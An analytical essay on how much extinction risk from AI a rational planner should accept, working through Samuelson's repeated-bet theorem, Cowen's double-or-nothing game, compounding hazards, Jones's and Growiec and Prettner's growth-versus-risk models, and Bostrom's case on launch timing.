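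Over lunch, Paul Samuelson offered his colleagues a coin toss that would win them $200 or lose them $100. One refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would accept 100 such tosses. The 100 tosses have an expected gain of $5,000 and, as Stefánsson notes in *Is risk aversion irrational?*, only a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing money. In *Risk and Uncertainty*, Samuelson proved that if his colleague would refuse a single toss at every level of wealth he might reach during the series, then accepting the series was inconsistent with maximizing expected utility.

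The clearest proof works backward from the last toss. Whatever the colleague has after 99 tosses, he would rather not take the hundredth, so he should prefer a series of 99 to a series of 100. Without the hundredth, the ninety-ninth is the last, and he should skip that too. By the same reasoning, he should skip every earlier toss, including the first.

Samuelson's theorem applies only to people who would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth. He warned in a footnote that a long series might be worth taking if single tosses become acceptable to a richer person and losses are not infinitely bad for a poorer one. Ross (1999) complains that readers of this deliberately limited theorem came to think that anyone who refuses one bet but accepts a series commits a fallacy. Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, considers people who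 mind a bet of fixed size less as they get richer. They accept a series if their wealth exceeds a threshold that rises with the number of bets. Someone with log utility accepts one of Samuelson's tosses if she has more than $200, two if she has more than about $250, and a hundred only if she has more than $10,000, the most she could lose. She may therefore accept one toss and refuse a hundred, the reverse of what Samuelson's colleague did.

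Stefánsson defends the colleague in another way. The proof assumes that if a person would prefer one option to another whatever the results of the earlier tosses, she must also prefer it before she knows those results. Expected utility theory implies this principle, but some people have reasonable-looking preferences that violate it. In one example, a lottery has 100 tickets and the player chooses between two prize schedules. Under the first, tickets 1 to 34 each win $2,400. Under the second, ticket 1 wins nothing and tickets 2 to 34 each win $3,500. The remaining tickets win nothing under either schedule. Someone who knew that her ticket was among the first 34 might take the certain $2,400. If she didn't know, she might prefer the schedule with the larger prize, because she would probably win nothing either way. If such preferences are rational, the colleague's may be too.

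This defence has a drawback. According to Stefánsson, the philosopher Johanna Thoma stresses that theories that permit such preferences can reject a bet considered alone but accept it as part of all the bets a person will face in her life. A government that followed one of these theories would therefore also have to decide whether to judge each dangerous technology alone or together with all the others.

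Repetition also has opposite effects on the two games. In Samuelson's series, the chance of a net loss falls from 50% after one toss to 0.04% after a hundred, because later wins can make up for earlier losses. In Cowen's game a loss is permanent, so the chance of having nothing rises from 49% to practically 100%. Repeating the bet therefore doesn't give someone who gambles with extinction the low chance of loss that attracted the colleague.

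Samuelson's theorem still applies to Cowen's game. Someone who would refuse one round at every level of value must refuse ten, and someone like Bankman-Fried, who would accept one at every level, must accept any fixed number. So if an expected-utility maximizer finds ten rounds intolerable, she must be willing to refuse a single round at some point between one Earth and 512. For example, if she sees no use for more than four Earths, she will play twice and then stop.

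For someone with a constant γ, the number of rounds on offer doesn't affect whether she should play. When γ is below 1, her utility is proportional to value raised to the power 1 − γ, and extinction has a utility of zero. Each round she plays multiplies her expected utility by p × 2^(1−γ), where p is the chance of winning. She should play every round if this factor is above 1 and none if it is below 1. In the 51/49 game she should refuse if γ is above 0.03, which is very close to linear utility. So MacAskill was wrong to think that a refusal must imply a future close to the upper bound of value. In the 90/10 game the cut-off is 0.85, and a person with γ = 0.5 should play all 200 rounds. MacAskill's reluctance to gamble with the blissful galaxy would require a γ above 0.97. If γ is 1 or above, she should refuse any game with a chance of extinction.

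Samuelson likewise held that an investor with a constant γ should keep the same share of her money in risky stocks over any horizon. The Economist's *When does the case for long-term investment make sense?* explains that this is true only under certain conditions. If good years tend to follow bad ones, for instance, a long horizon makes stocks safer. Civilization has no counterpart to this, because it cannot recover from extinction.

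Samuelson also explained how there can be safety in numbers. An insurer adds risks when it doubles the number of ships it insures, but if it doubles the number of its owners instead, each owner bears half as much risk. His colleague should have asked for 100 tosses at $2 against $1, which would have spread a single $100 stake over many coins. Ten technologies that could each kill everyone add risks that nobody can divide in this way.

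### What ruin forfeits

So far, every win has doubled everything civilization has, including its future. MacAskill's first response to Cowen was that almost all value lies in the future, so doubling the world as it is now would add little. Cowen replied that the future doubles too. This answers MacAskill's objection, but it makes the game a poor model of most technologies.

Suppose the present is worth 1 and the future 99. If a win doubles both, the gamble is worth 0.51 × 200 = 102, and refusing is worth 100. If a win doubles only the present, the gamble is worth 0.51 × (2 + 99), or about 51.5. Someone with linear utility should then refuse unless her chance of winning is above 99.01%. She is no more averse to risk than before, but winning no longer adds to the future, which losing would still wipe out entirely. Bankman-Fried's caveat about the second Earth raised the same issue, since a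 planet that people would have settled anyway adds little to the long-run total.

This also makes repetition matter in a way that it doesn't in Samuelson's theorem. Suppose a civilization expects to last some number of centuries, each worth 1, and has one chance to double the value of the present century by risking extinction. If this is its last century, it should accept a risk of up to 50%. With ten centuries left, counting the present one, it should accept up to 9%, and with a hundred left, up to 1%. Ordinary future opportunities can therefore justify considerable caution even when the utility function is linear, because only survivors get them.

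However, Demski's argument about repeated bets implies that later opportunities don't justify the same caution in someone with linear utility if they only multiply whatever she has. She has a reason to hold back for the sake of the future only if it includes something, like a salary, that would be worth just as much if she didn't win today.

If AI would improve every later century, as its advocates might argue, by curing ageing or permanently speeding up science, then Cowen's version of the game is the closer model. But if the same discoveries would come a little later without the gamble, a win only brings them forward, which adds little compared with the value of a long future. Much of the disagreement about acceptable risk may be about which of these is true.

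### One act and a policy

Taleb's remark that a second one-off risk will look as reasonable as the first is about policies. Accepting a 0.9% risk once leaves a 99.1% chance of survival, but a policy of accepting every such risk will almost certainly end in extinction if enough opportunities arise. This doesn't show that the single decision was wrong, because a civilization can take one risk and refuse the next.

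It can do so sensibly only if it has some reason to stop. A limit on total risk is one such reason. A civilization that will accept at most a 1% chance of ruin over some long period can take one risk of 1% or ten of about 0.1%, and should choose the gambles that offer the most benefit per unit of risk. An unimportant technology with a 0.5% risk might then be a poor choice even if its benefits seem to exceed its drawbacks, because it would use up half of the 1%.

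Nobody is in a position to impose such a limit. In Goetz's example, different governments take the risks in different centuries, and each faces its gamble only once. A government that loses its war suffers the full consequences, but no government lasts long enough to face the accumulated risk. The people who decide may therefore never think of a rule that would be sensible for a single immortal decision-maker.

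### Survival over many rounds

The chance of surviving a series of gambles is the product of the chances of surviving each one, given survival so far. If the hazard, meaning the chance of ruin in each round, is a constant 10%, the chance of surviving 20 rounds is 0.9²⁰, or 12%, and it tends to zero as the rounds continue. *Survival Strategies* (2008) calls these odds dismal but points out that indefinite survival is mathematically possible. If the hazard falls fast enough, a civilization has a positive chance of lasting forever. The table shows three hazards that all start at 10%.

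| Hazard in each round | Alive after 10 rounds | After 20 | After 1,000 | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 35% | 12% | practically 0 | 0 |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% … (10% divided by the round number) | 74% | 69% | 47% | 0 |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% … (halving) | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |

When no single hazard reaches 100%, the chance of surviving forever is above zero if and only if the hazards add up to a finite total. Hazards that start at 10% and halve each round add up to 20%. In the middle row, the total grows without limit, but so slowly that the chance of surviving a million rounds is still 24%. Over any period that people might plan for, the middle row is much closer to safety than to doom, even though ruin is eventually certain.

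*Survival Strategies* also shows how redundancy could produce a falling hazard. In its example, a hard drive has a 50% chance of surviving each year. If its owner has one working copy of her data in the first year, two independent copies in the second, three in the third, and so on, the chance that the data last for ever is 29%. Goetz objected to expecting the same from settlements on other planets, because catastrophes there would be correlated. A disease might spread between planets, or an attack on one might provoke retaliation against another.

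Hazards can also rise over time. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), the danger depends on how many people or groups can use a civilization-ending technology and how likely each is to use it. Suppose the number is constant and a civilization has an even chance of lasting 600 years. If the number instead grows by 1% a year, and each one is no more likely to use the technology than before, the 600 years falls to about 190.

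### Ten technologies and one unknown

In comparing nuclear power with AI, Alexander used ten technologies that each have even odds of going well. If the outcomes are independent and any failure is fatal, the chance of surviving all ten is 0.5¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, as he wrote. *Universal Doomsday* (2013) derives the same expression for several existential threats whose survival rates are unknown. It treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely for each threat, so the average is a half and the chance of surviving ten independent threats is again 1 in 1,024.

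But our uncertainty about ten similar technologies probably has a common source. If all ten share one unknown survival rate, and every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely, the chance of surviving them all is 1 in 11. If we would survive either all ten or none, it is 1 in 2. In both cases, the chance of surviving any one technology is still 1 in 2. Alexander's figure is therefore low almost entirely because it assumes independence.

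The effect is also strong at lower risks. Consider someone who thinks the hazard is equally likely to be zero or 20% in every round. She expects a 10% hazard in the first round. Over ten rounds, she is certain to survive if the hazard is zero and has a 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, chance if it is 20%. Her overall chance of survival is therefore 55%, compared with 35% for someone who is sure that the hazard is 10% in every round. Averaging the hazard estimates gives the right answer for a single round, but compounding that average over many rounds understates the chance of survival.

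If she is still alive after ten rounds, she should think it about 90% likely that there was never any danger, and her estimate of the risk in the next round should fall to about 2%. Someone who knew only the average survival record would think the world was growing safer, although the real hazard never changed. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) describes this effect in research on how long AI agents can work before they fail. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, first found that a constant hazard fitted the data, and later concluded that the hazard declines as a task goes on. The paper argues that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant hazard, would produce the same apparent decline, an effect long familiar in demography.

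An agent's developers can run the same task many times to distinguish between the two explanations, but humanity can't rerun its own history. Philosophers also disagree about whether people may treat their survival as evidence, since nobody would be there to observe humanity's extinction. This objection doesn't apply to the 55%, because she can calculate it before the first round.

### Is AI one draw or many?

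Whether AI resembles a single coin flip or a long series of flips depends partly on where the danger lies. If the main question is whether anyone can align systems more capable than people, the answer is probably much the same for every company that uses similar methods. The first such system would then carry most of the risk. If the main danger is that somebody will misuse AI to make a weapon, the risk lasts as long as people have access to AI and grows with the number who have it, as in the biotechnology model.

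Earlier successes may not count as exposures to ruin. If a company has released ten models without harm, but none of them could have killed everyone, it has not survived ten gambles with extinction. It may have learned to build safer systems, which would lower the hazard, but its record doesn't show that the hazard is low for a system with new abilities.

The median risk estimate of 10% in the AI Impacts survey already covered every future system. Spread evenly over ten generations of AI, it implies a hazard of about 1.05% for each. Mistaking the 10% for the hazard of each generation would give a total risk of 65%.

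The difference between one exposure and many also affects economic models. Besides a one-off risk, *The Economics of p(doom)* considers an extinction hazard that rises as AI makes the world richer. In one version the hazard is proportional to the logarithm of consumption, so when consumption grows exponentially, the hazard rises by the same amount each year. If it starts at 0.1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points a year, the chance of surviving 50 years is 27%, compared with 95% if it stays at 0.1%. In another version the hazard levels off at some maximum. When γ is above 1, utility is bounded, and the planner will accept only a very low maximum, however much AI speeds up growth. When γ is 1 or below, she will accept a much higher maximum, and faster growth raises it further.

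Calendar time is a poor way to count draws. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization linked to effective altruism, MacAskill discussed the possibility of AI bringing a century of progress in a decade. If a century of inventions contains 100 risks of 0.1% each, the chance of surviving them all is about 90% whether they arrive over a hundred years or ten. But the table of falling hazards shows how much survival depends on making each round safer than the one before, and people would have a tenth of the time to do that.

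A successful transition might also end the series. If the first safe superintelligence could prevent anyone from building a dangerous one, the hazard would drop sharply after a single large gamble, and a civilization that survived it could have a long future. Goetz considered such a single controlling power and disliked the prospect so much that he almost preferred 34 million years of merriment followed by extinction. If nothing ends the series, even a low hazard for each new system accumulates. At 0.5% a generation, with a new generation every year, the chance of extinction within a century is 39%.

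## How bad extinction is on a logarithmic scale

Whether people should accept a given chance of extinction depends on how bad extinction would be compared with what they stand to gain. Two models that both use a logarithm give opposite answers. In Kelly's model, no chance of ruin is acceptable, whatever the prize. In a model by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, a planner with log utility should accept a one-in-three chance of human extinction if it comes with a large enough rise in living standards. They disagree because Kelly takes the logarithm of what remains after ruin, which is minus infinity if nothing remains, while Jones gives extinction a finite value.

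### Two ways to score extinction

If extinction means zero wealth or zero people, its value on a logarithmic scale is minus infinity, so Kelly's model rules out even Alexander's vaccine. Buchholz and Schymura (2012) argue in *Expected utility theory and the tyranny of catastrophic risks* that expected utility theory handles very unlikely catastrophes badly when governments apply it to social decisions. Their phrase "tyranny of catastrophic risks" fits Kelly's model, where one possible outcome settles every decision, however improbable it is.

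*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) assigns a living person a utility of ū + log c each year, where c is her consumption and ū is a constant, and assigns a dead person zero. Death is a separate state, unrelated to very low consumption, so log 0 never comes up. Setting death at zero is a convention, because adding the same number to every outcome would change no decisions. Decisions do depend on ū, which sets how much better an ordinary life is than death.

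Jones gets ū from the value that American policymakers put on a life, about $10 million. This figure means that people will typically pay about $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, $10 million comes to $250,000 a year. Jones puts average consumption at around $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six times what a person consumes in it. If today's average consumption counts as 1, its logarithm is zero and ū is 6.

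On this scale, doubling a person's consumption adds 0.69 to her utility and killing her subtracts 6. Death is therefore as bad as a little under nine halvings of consumption, which would leave her with about $100 a year. For Kelly's gambler, no number of halvings is as bad as ruin. Because death is a finite loss on this scale, the vaccine is acceptable again. A one-in-a-hundred-billion chance of extinction lowers each person's expected utility by 0.00000000006, and a permanent raise of less than a thousandth of a cent a year would make up for it.

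### Jones's stopping rule

Jones imagines an AI that makes consumption grow at a rate g for as long as it runs, while creating a yearly hazard δ of killing everyone. A planner has to choose T, the number of years to run it. To keep the problem simple, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and the survivors then enjoy the same consumption for ever. If N is the population and ρ is the discount rate (how much less utility counts for each year that people have to wait for it), expected welfare is

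e^(−δT) × (N/ρ) × u(c), where c = e^(gT)

The first factor is the chance of survival. N and ρ multiply everything equally, so they don't affect the choice of T.

Suppose the AI has already raised consumption to c. Running it a little longer costs each person δ × u(c), the extra risk multiplied by the utility she would lose. It also raises her consumption by g × c, and each extra unit is worth u′(c), the slope of the utility function. The planner should continue as long as the gain is larger than the cost, and stop when they are equal. Dividing both by δ × c × u′(c) gives Jones's condition:

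v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/δ

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by yearly consumption, and it equals 6 today. When γ is 1 or more, v(c) rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and gain less from another dollar. The planner stops once life has become too valuable to risk for the growth gained per unit of hazard.

With log utility, c × u′(c) equals 1, so v(c) is 6 + log c. If the AI delivers 10% growth at a 1% yearly risk of extinction, g/δ is 10, and the planner stops when log c reaches 4. Consumption is then 55 times today's level. This takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction in that time is 33%.

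If γ is 2, utility is 7 − 1/c and v(c) is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is only 57% above today's. The planner stops there, after four and a half years and a 4% risk of extinction. If γ is 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years and a 2% risk.

With 10% growth and a 2% hazard, g/δ is 5. Jones sets today's value of life, v(c), to 6 for all three values of γ, so the planner should never switch the AI on at that hazard. If the hazard is below 1.67%, the planner should start in all three cases. γ affects how far the planner goes, but not whether to start.

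Jones calls his two hazard rates "completely made up", but the planner's choice is just as sensitive to the value of a year of life relative to consumption, which he takes from data. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) gives American consumption per person as $56,000. If a year of life is still valued at $250,000, it is worth about 4.5 times consumption. A planner with log utility who faces the 2% hazard should then run the AI for about five years, at a 10% risk of extinction, whereas under the earlier figure she should refuse to run it.

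Faster growth makes the planners' choices differ more. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, considers 30% growth at a 1% hazard. The planner then stops when a year of life is worth 30 times consumption. With γ = 2, this happens after five years, at a 5% risk of extinction. With log utility, it happens after 80 years, when consumption is 26 billion times today's and the chance of extinction is 55%.

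Jones's simple model also assumes that living standards would stand still without AI. The Forum post lets consumption grow by 2% a year whenever the AI is off, and spreads the growth and the risk over time. In the case that changes most, the best running time falls from 37 years to 15. Under log utility, the condition for stopping becomes

6 + log c + 0.02/ρ = (g − 0.02)/δ

The benefit of AI is now only the growth it adds, and the loss from extinction includes the growth that people would have had without it. With 10% growth, a 1% extinction hazard a year and a 4% discount rate, the planner stops using AI after 15 years, at a cumulative extinction risk of 14%. If the discount rate is 1%, she never starts using it.

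### A single gamble

If the planner can't stop halfway and must take or refuse a single gamble, the calculation is shorter. Extinction has a utility of zero, so she should accept as long as the risk is below

gain / (gain + loss)

where the gain is the utility added by winning and the loss is the utility of life as it is. Raising consumption 55-fold lifts log utility from 6 to 10, so it justifies a risk of at most 4/10, or 40%. This is higher than the 33% in the stopping problem because 40% is the point at which the whole gamble becomes worthless. A planner who can choose when to stop does so while she is still ahead. With γ = 2, the same prize lifts utility from 6 to only 6.98 and justifies a 14% risk.

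The table gives the highest acceptable risk for other prizes.

| Consumption multiplied by | Kelly's logarithm | Jones, log utility | Jones, γ = 2 | Jones, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 10% | 7.7% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 0 | 28% | 13.0% | 7.6% |
| 55 | 0 | 40% | 14.1% | 7.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 70% | 14.3% | 7.7% |
| Infinity | 0 | Anything below 100% | 14.3% | 7.7% |

The three versions of Jones's planner make fairly similar choices when the prize is small but differ when it is enormous, because bounded utility can rise very little after the first tenfold increase in wealth. With γ = 2, a person with unlimited wealth has a utility of 7, so her life is only about 17% better than an average American's today. Log utility has no upper limit, so a large enough fortune can justify any risk short of certain death. Jones finds this implication unappealing, which he says fits with economists' usual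 preference for γ above 1.

### Infinite wealth and longer lives

Jones's second model includes growth without AI. If the planner refuses the AI, people get 2% richer each year and 1% of them die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. If the planner accepts it, people face a single, immediate risk of extinction and, if they survive, get either 10% growth or a "singularity", which in this model is immediate infinite consumption. The AI may also halve the death rate, raising life expectancy to 200 years. These are the highest extinction risks the planner should accept.

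| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, halved mortality | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, halved mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ = 2, infinite consumption justifies an extinction risk of 7.1% here and 14.3% in the one-shot table. Ordinary growth accounts for the whole difference. At Jones's discount rate, 2% growth by itself closes half the gap between today's utility and the upper limit, so infinite consumption adds half as much utility as it does in the one-shot table.

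Halving mortality makes far more difference than infinite wealth to anyone with γ above 1. Jones told SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, that it raises the acceptable risk from 4% to 25% or more, which he called a surprise. Extra years of life don't have diminishing returns in the model. After accounting for discounting and deaths, constant utility forever is worth 50 years of that utility at the present mortality rate and about 67 years at half that rate. The extra years would justify a 25% risk of extinction even if nobody became richer.

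A planner who cares more about the distant future is more cautious if AI only raises consumption, but less cautious if it also halves mortality. When Jones lowers the discount rate, the acceptable risk for infinite wealth at γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, since the same wealth has to compensate for risking a larger future. When the AI also halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%. The lower death rate makes the population grow half a percentage point faster every year, forever, and a patient planner gives great weight to the additional people.

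Jones suspects that readers will blame this on his fixed birth rate, so he offers an example without permanent population growth. If a fixed number of people are born each year and their lifespan doubles, the population eventually doubles too. A utilitarian who doesn't discount the future should accept up to a 50% chance of extinction to bring that about.

### When more people count as more value

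That 50% is also the limit in Cowen's game, where the prize is a second Earth. The models are conservative about extinction because extra consumption is worth less the more people already have, and this reason doesn't apply when the prize is more people. On a total view, the value of a population is proportional to its size if the lives are equally good, whatever γ is. A planner with this view and γ = 2 should therefore refuse a 15% risk of extinction in return for infinite wealth but accept a 49% risk in return for twice as many people.

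According to the Forum post, if the population grows at a rate n while the AI runs, the stopping condition becomes v(c) = g/(δ − n), so each percentage point of population growth cancels a percentage point of hazard. Without population growth, Jones's planner should never switch on the AI with 10% growth and a 2% hazard. If that AI also makes the population grow by 1% a year, the right-hand side of the condition rises from 5 to 10. With log utility, she should then run it for 40 years, at a 55% risk of extinction. If n is as large as δ, she should never switch it off.

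*Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, a Substack post, objects that a society that followed such a rule at every turning point would certainly destroy itself. It compares several ways of valuing population. In Jones's original model, with halved mortality, the acceptable risk is 30%. If AI doubles population growth from 1% to 2% a year, this rises to 52%. If value rises only with the logarithm of population, which the post likens to the Kelly criterion, the figure is 36%, and with a still more curved function it is 8%.

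In the logarithmic version of this model, the acceptable risk of extinction depends on the unit used to count people and the value assigned to extinction. The post keeps the value of extinction at zero and counts today's population as 1, on the grounds that adding a constant to a utility function changes nothing. That is true only if the same constant is added to the value of extinction. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so a world whose population never changed would be worth no more than an empty one, and the planner should accept almost any risk to double it. If we count people individually instead, the logarithm of eight billion is 22.8, doubling the population adds 0.69, and the acceptable risk is 3%. If the value of extinction is the logarithm of a population of zero, which is minus infinity, no risk is acceptable.

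### A much stricter planner

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner ask almost the same question as Jones and get much lower answers. The 0.28% limit on a one-off extinction risk comes from their preferred case, in which γ is 1.5, the discount rate is 3%, and AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. (The text of the April 2026 version gives the limit as 0.0028% at one point, but its table lists 0.0028 as a proportion.) With γ = 2, the limit is about one in 87,000.

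Most of the gap comes from where they set the zero point of utility. In their utility function, life is as good as death when consumption equals 1, which they interpret as bare subsistence. Their table implies that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that level. A year of life is then worth about 430 times a year's consumption when γ is 1.5, compared with six times in Jones's model. The next table uses their growth and discount rates and changes only the value of a year of life.

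| γ | Value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Highest acceptable risk in their model | Highest acceptable risk if a year of life is worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3 | Anything below 100% | Anything below 100% |
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 7.8% |

So the 0.28% is only partly a result about risk aversion. At $40,000 of consumption, it depends on valuing a year of life at about $17 million, roughly 70 times Jones's figure. With γ = 2, that value would be nearly $1.9 billion. One could defend such values as expressing the view that extinction is much worse than the deaths it involves, but they don't follow from how people behave when their own lives are at risk. Jones's estimate starts from that behaviour, so his cut-offs seem the better guide to what ordinary preferences imply.

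Growiec and Prettner also consider an AI that is certain to kill everyone, but only after a delay. In their preferred case, the planner should accept the AI if extinction comes at least 196 years later. This is nearly the same result as the 0.28%, because with a 3% discount rate, everything after 196 years makes up about 0.28% of the value of a constant future. Someone who rejects discounting the welfare of later generations has no reason to accept this trade.

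The planner with log utility would accept a 45% risk if she had no better option, but even she should pay heavily to reduce it. Growiec and Prettner calculate that she would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. Her consumption is growing by 30% a year, so she would be as rich as before after about seven years. Jones (2025) finds that large spending is justified even without such fast growth. If the risk is 1% over a decade and spending could remove half of it, he calculates that Americans should spend 15.8% of GDP a year on reducing it. This counts only people already alive. His model allows for a term for future generations, but he sets it to zero because choosing a value raises what he calls "complicated philosophical issues".

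### The risk aversion of those who decide

These planners act for everybody, but in reality a few people may make the decisions about AI. Growiec and Prettner think that political leaders and the heads of AI companies may be exceptionally willing to take risks, judging by their careers and public appearances, and that competition may push them further. Someone with γ = 1 could then decide on behalf of people with γ = 1.5. By the figures in their table, the person deciding would accept a 10% chance of extinction, which is about 36 times the highest chance that the people bearing the risk would accept.

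Wealth should have the opposite effect, making people less willing to accept the risk. In Jones's model with γ = 2, someone who consumes half the average values a year of life at 2.5 times her own yearly consumption, while someone who consumes twice the average values it at 13 times hers. If an AI offers 10% growth at a 2% hazard, the poorer person should want it and the richer one should not. A wealthy executive who goes ahead anyway must have a lower γ than the people around her, believe the hazard is lower, or expect to gain something other than consumption.

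### What a scale of consumption leaves out

Economists estimate γ from people's choices about their own money, such as how much to save and what risks to take for higher pay. Growiec and Prettner warn that using the same number for humanity's willingness to risk extinction takes them into "uncharted territory". A person may have little use for a third house and still think that a future with cures for every disease, or with a thousand more centuries of art and science, would be enormously better than the present. We can't infer how much she values such a future from her γ for houses. The γ in Cowen's game measured how quickly additional worlds lose value, and somebody could consistently have a γ of 2 for consumption and zero for worlds.

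This objection can support either boldness or caution. If life could become much more than 17% better, the prize is larger than it is for Jones's bounded planner. But if people could also reach that better future without the gamble, extinction would destroy more, which lowers the acceptable risk.

The models are also unreliable at the bottom of the scale. With γ = 2, utility reaches zero at a seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year, and below that level life counts as worse than death. Billions of people live on less. A disaster that left everyone alive with a tenth of today's average American consumption would count as worse than extinction, which is absurd. Jones's model can therefore be used to compare wealth with extinction, but it shouldn't be used to evaluate a collapse that leaves poor survivors. Utility functions with γ above 1 have an upper limit but no lower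 one. *Bliss, Catastrophe, and Rational Policy* proposes functions with both limits, which would rule out infinitely bad outcomes as well as infinitely good ones.

Another difficulty, which Jones raises himself, is that his planner adds up individual risks and so treats a 10% chance that everybody dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, because it leaves no survivors and no later generations.

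In the formula for a single gamble, the acceptable risk depends heavily on how bad extinction is assumed to be. Under log utility, raising consumption 55-fold is a gain of 4. If extinction is no worse than the deaths of everyone alive in the model, the loss is 6 and the acceptable risk is 40%. If it is ten times as bad, the loss is 60 and the acceptable risk falls to 6%. If it is a hundred times as bad, the acceptable risk is 0.7%. As the loss grows without limit, the acceptable risk approaches zero, which is the Kelly criterion's limit. Someone who puts a finite figure on the loss can therefore be far more cautious than Jones's planner and still approve of the vaccine.

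Growiec and Prettner suggest that a special aversion to extinction would add to the discount rate. This doesn't work for an immediate risk. In their preferred case, raising the discount rate from 3% to 5% lowers the acceptable risk only from 0.280% to 0.278%, whereas doubling the badness of extinction would roughly halve it. Discounting also makes the future count for less, but people who fear extinction more than an equal number of separate deaths usually do so because they think the future counts for a great deal.

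## When refusing the gamble is also risky

A gambler who dislikes the odds can decline to bet and keep their money. The Kelly criterion assumes this safe option exists and compares every bet with it. Civilization has no such option, because even if it refuses to build advanced AI, an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war could still destroy it. The risk that remains after refusing a gamble is the background risk, and it can change whether the gamble is worth taking.

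Kelly's logarithm gives minus infinity to any option with some chance of extinction, so the rule favors refusing all-or-nothing bets only if refusing is perfectly safe. If refusing also carries some risk of extinction, both options score the same and the rule gives no basis for choosing between them. One natural replacement is to pick whichever option gives humanity the better chance of survival. Another is to ask how long the people now alive can expect to live, a question the philosopher Nick Bostrom takes up in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026).

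### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom thinks building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is more like having heart bypass surgery than playing Russian roulette, the comparison several writers have made. A patient who refuses the surgery has a small risk of dying on any given day, but will probably be dead within months. The operation might kill her, but it might also give her many healthy years. Humanity's equivalent of the heart disease is ordinary mortality, with about 170,000 deaths a day. A superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure every disease and reverse ageing. Bostrom argues that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" in reply to those who warn that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence.

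His paper takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. Much of his earlier work was instead about the enormous number of people who might live in the future.

His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. Suppose that people now alive have an average of 40 years left. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has about a 0.07% chance of dying in a given year. If AI gave everyone that death rate permanently, they could expect to live another 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If the launch kills everybody with probability δ, their life expectancy is (1 − δ) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as

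δ < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

A 3% chance of living 1,400 years is worth 42 years on average, slightly more than the 40 years that people already have, so a 97% risk of death would be acceptable by this measure. The acceptable risk is this high almost entirely because the potential gain is so large. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

The calculation values the thousandth year of a life as much as the next one. Bostrom's later models relax this in two ways. The first is to discount future years, so that a life with a yearly death rate m and a discount rate ρ is worth 1/(m + ρ) years. At a 3% discount rate, the 40 years are worth 18.2 and the 1,400 are worth only 32.6, so the highest acceptable risk falls to 44%. The second is to add relative risk aversion over years of life, with a γ of 0.26 based on studies of how people value longer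 and shorter lives. Bostrom also allows for life being better after AI. In the table, each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years against 40, all years equal | 97% |
| 3% discount rate | 44% |
| Life is twice as good after AI | 72% |
| γ of 0.26 for years of life | 61% |

The last figure depends heavily on γ. At 0.9 it would be 12%, and at 1, where the value of a life is the logarithm of its length, no risk of immediate death would be acceptable. Bostrom's thresholds are high partly because he thinks extra years lose value slowly. They also lose value slowly in Jones's model, which is why the planner accepted so much more risk when AI halved mortality.

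### Now or later

A patient who would rather have the operation than never have it may still do best to wait for a better surgeon. The 97% figure comes from comparing the operation only with never having it, so it doesn't help the patient decide whether to wait.

To compare launching now with launching later, suppose first that only humanity's survival matters. If the risk from AI is δ today and would be δ′ after a delay of t years, and h is the yearly hazard from everything else, the chances of survival are

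1 − δ if people launch now

e^(−ht) × (1 − δ′) if they wait

The factor e^(−ht) is the chance of surviving the delay. The formula assumes that a successful AI removes the background risk. If it doesn't, people face the same hazard whether they launch now or later, so the delay adds no risk.

Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* offers a rough value for h. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 6, and the chance of one caused by AI at 1 in 10. These figures include permanent collapse as well as extinction. Excluding AI, the risk is about 7% a century, or 0.07% a year. At that rate, a ten-year delay carries a 0.7% risk. If the delay reduced the risk from AI from 20% to 5%, humanity's chance of survival would rise from 80% to about 94%.

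Ord's estimate could be badly wrong without affecting this conclusion. The chance of survival after the delay is 93.6% if the background risk is 14% a century, and 94.7% if it is 3.5%. The delay would be a mistake only if the background risk were above 1.7% a year, which would compound to 82% over a century. The result depends far more on how much people reduce the risk from AI during the delay. If that risk were still 20% after ten years, the wait would have lowered the chance of survival from 80% to 79.4%.

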